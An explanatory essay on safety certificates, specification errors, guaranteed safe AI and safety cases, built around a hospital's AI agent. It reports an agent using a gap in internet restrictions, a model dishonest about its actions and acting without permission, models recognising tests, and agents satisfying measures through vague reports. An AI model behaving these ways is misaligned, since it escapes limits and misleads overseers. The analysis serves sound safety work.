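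The safety lead can make the check easier by judging cases instead of formulas. Before anyone translates her rule, she could describe ten patients and write down whether the rule should allow what happened to each. One would be a patient who develops chest pain an hour after arriving and never sees a doctor. The formula without the G allows this, so running it on the ten cases would expose the mistake. Judging the cases takes no knowledge of logic, only the ability to recognize harm, which labeling records also requires.

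Software can also produce the cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translated dangerous driving situations into STL and used STL Debugger, which displays examples of what a formula means. The researchers found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. They were a few specialists and did not run a controlled test, and the study by Hurley and colleagues is a reason for caution. But participants in that study had to invent the examples themselves. Neither experiment tested whether people do better when a tool picks revealing examples and they only have to judge them.

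Cases can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to include, so the burden shrinks most when the safety lead knows what she wants but has trouble expressing it. Demonstrations can also help a little when she has overlooked something, by reminding her of rules she had forgotten, though she still has to decide which ones are worth keeping.

### Rules written by professionals

A hospital might hope that a team of specialists would do better than one safety lead. AI companies employ such teams to write model specifications, long documents that describe how their language models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where these documents fail.

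They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations and had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting claiming that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. They put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favored either value. They expected models to disagree most where the written rules leave room for interpretation.

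To test this, they took five OpenAI models, all trained to follow OpenAI's published specification, and had three AI judges decide whether each answer complied with it. An answer failed if most of the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

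If five models give very different answers and none complies, the models may all be at fault, or it may be impossible to comply. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording open to several interpretations. They also found cases where very different answers all complied because the rules were too general to distinguish good answers from poor ones.

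The judges had trouble too. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification. On the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. If a safety test relied on such judges, its certificate would depend on a voting rule that the constraint doesn't mention.

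These percentages don't show how often the rules fail in ordinary use, because the requests were written to force a conflict. No people judged compliance, either. Still, the method is easy to copy. The safety lead could ask five doctors and nurses to apply her written rule separately to 50 difficult patient cases. She should clarify the rule where they disagree, but they may share a blind spot even where they agree.

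Formally verified software can still have bugs. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington searched for bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that other researchers had proved correct. They found 16, none of them in the proven protocol code. Most were at the boundary between that code and the unverified software around it, where the proofs relied on false assumptions, such as those about files and the network. A few were in the specifications or in the tools that ran the checks.

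This differs in emphasis from the view of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Hurley and colleagues quote as attributing virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. But a false assumption about the network is also a kind of unsafe requirement, though nobody wrote it down as one. In the hospital, the safety test corresponds to the proven code, and a mistake is more likely in the steps around it. For example, the export from the records system might leave the harm field blank for patients who died in an ambulance, and the algorithm might read a blank as 0. Reviewing g would not reveal this, so someone has to trace a few known cases of harm from the ward to the score.

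### Treating the constraint as evidence

All these aids are meant to help people write the right constraint. Another approach is to assume that the written constraint is probably wrong and use it as evidence of what its author wants. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed inverse reward design, which does this for objectives. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot while thinking of a landscape of grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The designer wasn't considering lava, so the reward is not a useful guide to it, and a cautious robot avoids it.

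The method starts with a list of possible true goals and a probability for each. It then estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if each goal were the true one. A reward is likely if pursuing it would have served that goal well in the situation the designer had in mind. Goals that differ only in other situations all remain plausible.

In the triage constraint, "recorded harm" could mean only harm that brings patients back to this hospital, or it could stand for all harm after discharge. If the doctors currently keep every patient from far away, the two readings lead to almost the same decisions, so the safety lead's wording doesn't favor either. They lead to different decisions about a model that sends distant patients home. An algorithm that treated the constraint as evidence would avoid such a model or return the question to her.

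The algorithm could run a safety test for every plausible reading and return the candidate only if it passed them all. The certificate would then hold for what she meant, provided that her meaning was among the readings tested. The tests wouldn't need to split δ, as tests for a list of separate harms do. If only one reading is the true one, a bad candidate has to pass that reading's test to be returned, and the chance of this is at most δ regardless of the other tests. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that her meaning isn't on the list, the total risk at δ = 0.05 could be as high as 25%, if one is willing to add a degree of belief to a statistical error rate.

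The extra tests also need data. Testing the reading "all harm", for example, takes something like telephone follow-up, and without that data the algorithm has to refuse. The readings should only add tests. If software could relax the limit on the grounds that she didn't mean 2%, she would lose the written commitment that makes a constraint easy to dispute and enforce.

Assistance games extend the idea to repeated interaction. In these models, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine does better by learning from what the person does and by accepting corrections. This depends on an accurate model of how people's choices reflect their goals, and on the true goal being among those the machine considers. Suppose the machine considers only harm within a week and harm within a month, but the safety lead cares about harm within a year. Each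 of her corrections will make the month look more likely, until the machine is almost certain of it and has little reason to consult her. She would have to notice from its decisions that it had never considered harm within a year.

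## Deciding whether to rely on such a certificate for advanced AI

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital an AI agent that, beyond triage, reads records, books beds, orders supplies, writes to patients and carries out other staff requests on the hospital's computers. The vendor trained it with a Seldonian algorithm and supplies a certificate at δ = 0.05. The statistics are the same as for the triage model, but they depend on conditions that are harder for a general agent to meet.

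| What the certificate depends on | Triage model | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that someone can score before deployment | Recorded harm after discharge | Available for some behaviors and not for others |
| Test data that resemble use | Last year's patients | Requests that staff have not thought of yet |
| A safe fallback after No Solution Found | Doctors decide, as they do now | Staff or an older version, if they can still do the work |
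| A limit on the total risk from repeated training | A few runs a year | Many versions, most of which the hospital never sees |

### Test data that resemble use

The triage certificate assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, which is roughly true in an ordinary year. But staff will find new uses for the agent once they learn what it can do, so the requests in the test will soon be out of date. People also change their behavior around a new machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, though the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three failures. Either estimate holds only until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more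 aggressively around them. They advise developers to assume that conditions will change, because powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

Some users will also search for requests that defeat the safeguards. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, users got around its safety measures within a day.

A model can also recognize a test and behave differently in it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers track whether their models recognize tests and set blocking thresholds for this. If an agent recognizes 80% of its test tasks and behaves well in those, a true harm rate of 5% looks like 1%. Records that miss four harms in five would understate the rate by the same amount, and a larger test doesn't reduce the error.

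The vendor can make the test closer to actual use by running the agent on real staff requests with its actions switched off. This works for one-step tasks, but in longer tasks each step depends on the result of the previous one. For example, an agent that orders a blood test has no result to act on if nobody draws the blood.

### A safe fallback

If the first candidate fails its safety test, the staff can go on booking beds as they do now. After three years with the agent, they may have forgotten how, or the hospital may have cut their jobs. If a new candidate failed then, the hospital would have only an old version that the vendor certified on three-year-old requests. To be able to reject a candidate safely, the safety lead has to keep enough trained staff to take over, and she should count their salaries as part of the agent's cost.

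A refusal also comes too late to prevent harm during training. Training a triage model on old records harms nobody, but an agent that learns by using real tools can do damage before anyone tests it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The Seldonian framework has no equivalent precaution because its guarantee covers only the system that the algorithm returns.

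OpenAI's decision in the same month to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests resembles No Solution Found. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. She said it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

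This was not a Seldonian test, and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra works like a limit set relative to current practice, so it carries over any faults of the older model. But the decision does show why the fallback matters. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI gave up little by keeping it. A company whose only alternative was a two-year-old model would have found the same decision much harder.

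### A budget for repeated training

As with the hospital's monthly retraining, the risk of a violation adds up from run to run. Over k runs, the guarantee is only

Pr(at least one violating system) ≤ kδ.

For ten runs at δ = 0.05, the bound on the probability that at least one violates its constraint is 0.5. The true probability may be much lower, but the certificates don't establish that. Even if the runs were independent, the bound would only fall to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.4.

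Refused runs also count against the error budget δ. Suppose that every agent the vendor can train violates the constraint, and that each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the vendor retrains after each refusal, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten candidates passes. The hospital then receives a certificate at δ = 0.05 and may never hear about the refusals. Loosening the constraint after a failure and testing again has the same effect. OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra involve such a sequence. According to the interview that thezvi quotes, the company hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That is a sensible way to fix a fault, but if a developer kept retraining until a version passed, the final pass would be weaker evidence than it looks.

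To keep the total risk at 5%, the vendor can divide δ among the runs in advance. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can give run i a share of

δᵢ = 0.05 × 6 / (π² i²),

because these shares add up to 0.05 however many runs there are. The table uses the 2% limit, the 1.3% sample rate and Hoeffding's inequality from the triage example.

| Division of the risk | δ in run 10 | Cases needed in run 10 | Bound on total risk |
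|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every run | 0.05 | about 30,600 | Grows by 5% per run |
| Equal shares for ten runs | 0.005 | about 54,100 | 5% |
| Shrinking shares for any number of runs | 0.0003 | about 82,600 | 5% |

If each run gets a smaller share of δ than the one before, run 100 would need about 129,600 cases, which a software company could probably collect. The test cases must also not influence the candidate, which is a stricter requirement. Once engineers have looked at why a candidate failed and adjusted the training, they need new cases for the next test. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor how many runs it made, how it divided δ and whether it reused any test data.

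### Limiting how far each update departs

Another way to handle repeated updates is to restrict each new version to behavior that the old one has already tried. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a method that does this without retraining. The user sets a tolerance α for the average rate of violations and supplies a safe policy, meaning any existing system whose risk she accepts. For each action, the method caps the new version's probability at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

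Suppose the hospital's old agent nearly always asks staff to confirm its decisions, while a new version acts alone much more often. With β = 2, the limit works as follows:

| Action | Harm when the agent takes it | Old version | New version | New version, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask staff to confirm | 0% | 90% | 40% | 66.7% |
| Send a routine message alone | 1% | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Change a medication order alone | 20% | 1% | 40% | 3.3% |
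| **Overall harm** | | **0.29%** | **8.2%** | **0.97%** |

With a tolerance of 1%, the limited version is acceptable, but at β = 3 its harm rate would be 1.27%. The method starts with a small β, which nearly reproduces the safe version, and raises it until the estimated risk exceeds α. It doesn't have access to the harm rates in the table, so it estimates the risk from the safe version's records by importance sampling, as in the triage example, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case.

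In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated protein design task in which some sequences are invalid. Without a limit on invalid proposals, over 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. With the limit, the share stayed near the user's tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% makes sense for invalid proposals in a simulation but not for harm to patients.

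For the hospital, the method has an advantage over a plain safety test, because a candidate that is limited rather than refused can still do part of its job. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers the average over both the tasks and the data used to set β. A procedure could average 1% harm by setting β well nine times in ten, with no harm, and badly once in ten, with harm in 10% of tasks. A Seldonian guarantee with a 1% limit and δ = 0.05 would rule out such a procedure. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions, and that a change in the mix of tasks may require new calibration.

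The limit on new behavior also makes the method restrictive for a general agent. An action that the old version never took keeps a probability of zero, because β times zero is zero. The vendor would have to let the old version try new actions occasionally, and for some actions even one try would be unacceptable.

### Three constraints for an agent

The conditions so far concern data and training. Whether a measure exists depends on what the safety lead wants to forbid, as three candidates for the agent show:

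| The agent must not | Can someone score it before deployment? | Can people observe a violation? | How the agent could satisfy the measure and still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to computers outside an approved list | Yes | Yes, in network logs | Use an approved service to reach others |
| Deceive the user | Partly | Only if a record contradicts the agent | Give vague or selective reports |
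| Contribute to a catastrophe | No | Often only afterwards, if at all | Do something harmless that someone else makes dangerous |

For connections, g can be the share of tasks in which the agent tries to reach an unapproved address, minus a limit. Nobody needs to judge intentions, and the network equipment keeps the log, so the agent can't edit it. A firewall can block such attempts directly, but certifying a limit on them is still useful because firewalls have gaps. If the agent tries in 1 task out of 1,000, and 1 attempt in 100 finds a gap, a service that handles 50,000 tasks a day will have a connection to an unapproved address about every two days. The measure doesn't cover harm through approved connections, such as an agent emailing the wrong patient's records from the hospital's own mail server.

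Deception is harder to measure because the word covers many things. The vendor can easily measure one part by comparing the agent's reports with the logs of its actions. If the agent reports that it notified the ward but no message left the system, the task scores 1. This check would catch some of the dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also count honest mistakes, but that hardly matters to the patient, who needs the ward to be notified either way.

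An agent can satisfy this measure by saying less, since a report like "I have dealt with the request" doesn't contradict the logs. The safety lead could require the agent to list every action, so that omissions count too, but a complete list can still mislead if the one failed action is hard to spot among fifty successful ones. Detecting that takes human judges, and Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human judgments can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. The safety lead could therefore certify that the agent's reports match the logs, and should describe the constraint that way instead of calling it "no deception".

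There is no usable score for whether an agent contributes to a catastrophe. Testers can't let a catastrophe happen, and a test in which none happens shows little about so rare an event. The agent's contribution might also look ordinary. It might order a chemical or repair a server, which would become harmful only because of what other people do months later.

The usual substitute is to measure whether the system could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes total inability to cause one among the arguments a developer could make. Testers can check for this before deployment by setting tasks that a dangerous system would be able to do. The argument gets weaker as the hospital's agent becomes more capable, and a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with their methods, did not get the agent to succeed.

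### Proving safety from a model of the world

If a harm is too rare or too terrible to sample, a developer could try to calculate whether it can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
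- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the model and produces a proof or bound that others can audit.

Suppose the agent controls the oxygen supply of a small ward. In the world model, patients use at most 40 liters a minute. The safety specification is that the tank must not run empty before staff can connect the reserve, which takes them 10 minutes. The verifier therefore accepts any plan that always keeps at least 400 liters in the tank, and it can check this for every possible sequence of events in the model. But if a flu wave raises demand to 60 liters a minute, 400 liters last less than 7 minutes. The proof would still be correct, because it only covers demand of up to 40 liters a minute.

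Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in very capable systems. Testers may miss serious failures, and someone could use cryptography to hide a backdoor that is almost impossible to find. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but later theory cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They accept weaker guarantees than proof, such as a bound on the probability of a violation, but require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They also concede that harm is hard to define formally and suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. They think the public should ideally decide, through collective deliberation, how much risk is acceptable.

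In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software testing tool with about a million users, objects that a certificate doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer now has to convince people that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would prefer that researchers spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He also argues that verification tools can't usefully handle a model with even a few billion parameters. He still considers formal verification valuable as part of a portfolio.

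Other critics cite the *Perseverance* rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified the landing software, but this only addressed bugs in the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and on one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so eliminating the software risk would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. The critics also ask how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. A Seldonian certificate has the same problem. If a hospital uses the agent over the internet, the vendor can replace the certified version overnight, so the certificate has to identify the version it covers and the hospital has to be able to check that it is using that version.

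Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can include things that couldn't happen, as long as it includes everything that could. In the oxygen example, the modeler could assume a demand of 80 liters a minute, which would require 800 liters in the tank. The verifier would then reject some safe plans, but a flu wave at 60 liters would no longer break the guarantee. A monitor could also compare real demand with the model and hand control to a simpler system if demand rose above 80. The verifier checks what the system proposes to do, so supporters don't propose to prove anything about its billions of parameters.

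Proponents recommend the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. They do not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Critics see a contradiction, because the argument that the approach is important is about general AI, while the argument that it is feasible is about closed systems. Critics also argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

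The point about monitoring seems weak, since a proof about a model doesn't show that the model is right, and the monitor checks that. The contradiction is more serious, at least for the hospital. Most of its agent's work involves language and individual people, so supporters' own description excludes most of the job. The agent's control of the oxygen supply fits the description well, and the vendor could prove something useful about it. Supporters argue that securing many such systems would matter, since attacking them is one way an AI could do great damage.

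### Comparing the two kinds of guarantee

| | Seldonian algorithm | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to write | A measure g, a limit and δ | A safety specification and a world model |
| Link to the real world | A sample of real cases | The world model |
| Coverage | An average over cases like those in the sample | In the strongest form, every case in the model |
| If the check fails | No Solution Found | The verifier rejects the system or its plan |

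Both methods keep the specification separate from the system and check the result against it, and neither can detect a harm that the specification leaves out. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore applies to both, but a Seldonian algorithm moves less of the problem into writing the specification. The triage model needs no theory of why patients fall ill, because the held-out records take the place of a world model. This saves a lot of work when the harm is routine and there are plenty of records. For a catastrophe there are no records, and the developer needs some kind of world model anyway, at least to predict the consequences of the agent's actions.

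A third approach calculates a probability of harm for each action while the system is running. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this kind of guarantee, in which an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm becomes reliable as computing power grows. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the definition, has worked with other researchers on guardrails that would compute such a bound and block an action if the bound is too high. The researchers don't assume that the system's best guess about the world is right, so the bound must account for other plausible explanations.

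Suppose the agent receives a notice that a medicine is unsafe and is about to message 300 patients telling them to stop taking it. The hospital's rule blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm.

| Explanation | Probability | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The notice is genuine | 90% | 0.1% |
| It concerns a different batch | 8% | 5% |
| It is a forgery | 2% | 90% |

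The most likely explanation gives a 0.1% chance of harm, and the average over all three is about 2.3%, so either calculation would allow the messages to be sent. A cautious guardrail could instead consider every explanation that is at least 1% likely and use the one with the highest chance of harm. That chance is 90%, so the guardrail would block the messages until a person has checked the notice.

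This guardrail suits an agent better than an average over many tasks, because a single message can do great harm. But it needs much more than a Seldonian algorithm does, since the true explanation has to be on the list with enough probability to count. If nobody considered a forgery, the worst explanation on the list would give a 5% chance of harm, and the messages would be sent. A guarantee that the estimates improve with computing power doesn't show how accurate they are today. Someone also still has to define serious harm, so the guardrail doesn't remove the task of writing the specification.

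### The case for using certificates anyway

These objections are strongest against a certificate that a system is safe in general, and a claim that it keeps to one limit is easier to defend. People who disagree about what counts as harm can still agree on whether the agent contacted a computer outside the approved list. Such constraints don't require a complete account of human values, and several of them together can cover much of what a hospital fears. They still leave gaps, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes gives a reason to expect problems there if the agent is capable and its objective rewards exploiting them.

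A test of outputs also doesn't depend on knowing why a system fails. The safety test counts the agent's unapproved connections whether they result from corrupted training data, a badly written objective or a goal it learned by accident. This is useful because researchers can't yet read a large model's aims from its parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI system might fail to adopt the intended goals even if its designers specify them correctly. A limit on outputs applies to that failure too. But testing can't reveal a fault that the test cases don't trigger, such as a backdoor that responds only to one secret phrase.

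Requiring a certificate also changes the default. If a vendor normally releases a product unless testers find a problem, weak testing makes release more likely. For example, an agent with a true harm rate of 2.5% has an 8% chance of causing no harm in 100 test tasks. Under a 2% limit with δ = 0.05, 100 tasks are too few even if none causes harm, and the algorithm should return No Solution Found. About 150 harm-free tasks would be enough with an exact test, and far more would be needed with Hoeffding's inequality. A vendor that wants a certificate therefore has a reason to test more. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that developers of high-risk systems should bear the burden of showing that their systems are safe.

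Refusal is a sound default only if people accept it. A hospital that has already announced the new agent, or a vendor whose competitor has just released one, will be tempted to raise the limit after a failed test. The algorithm can't prevent this, but the safety lead can make it harder by publishing the constraint and δ before training begins and requiring someone outside the project to approve any change.

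### The certificate within a safety case

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power don't rely on a single test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer writes down the main claim, the supporting claims and the evidence for each, and reviewers look for weak claims.

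AI companies have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

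According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model. They advise developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and to have both people and AI agents check the training data. Developers should hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. They should also have their own models attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments where training takes place. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that alerts a person and pauses training before a model does harm.

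These are mostly precautions, without a numerical guarantee that they work, but they cover the period before a Seldonian safety test, when an agent could already cause damage. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that this slows its releases. The commentator who reported on GPT-6.1 Astra doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

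A certificate could provide part of the evidence in such an argument. For the hospital's agent, the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The constraints cover the serious harms | Hazard analysis with staff, and reports of past incidents |
| Each measure tracks the harm it stands for | Follow-up of a random sample of the agent's tasks |
| The agent satisfies the constraints | A Seldonian certificate, with a count of all training runs |
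| The test resembles use | A trial on real requests, and monitoring for new kinds of request |
| The hospital can manage without the agent | Drills in which staff take over its work |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 strengthens only the vendor's evidence that the agent satisfies the constraints. A reviewer who finds no evidence that the test resembles actual use should ask for a trial before asking for a higher confidence level. The safety lead can also approve the agent one task at a time. She can probably support all five claims for booking beds, since requests are repetitive, mistakes soon become apparent and staff can take over. For messages about medication, she may have little evidence beyond the certificate, so she should have a nurse review the agent's messages before they reach patients.
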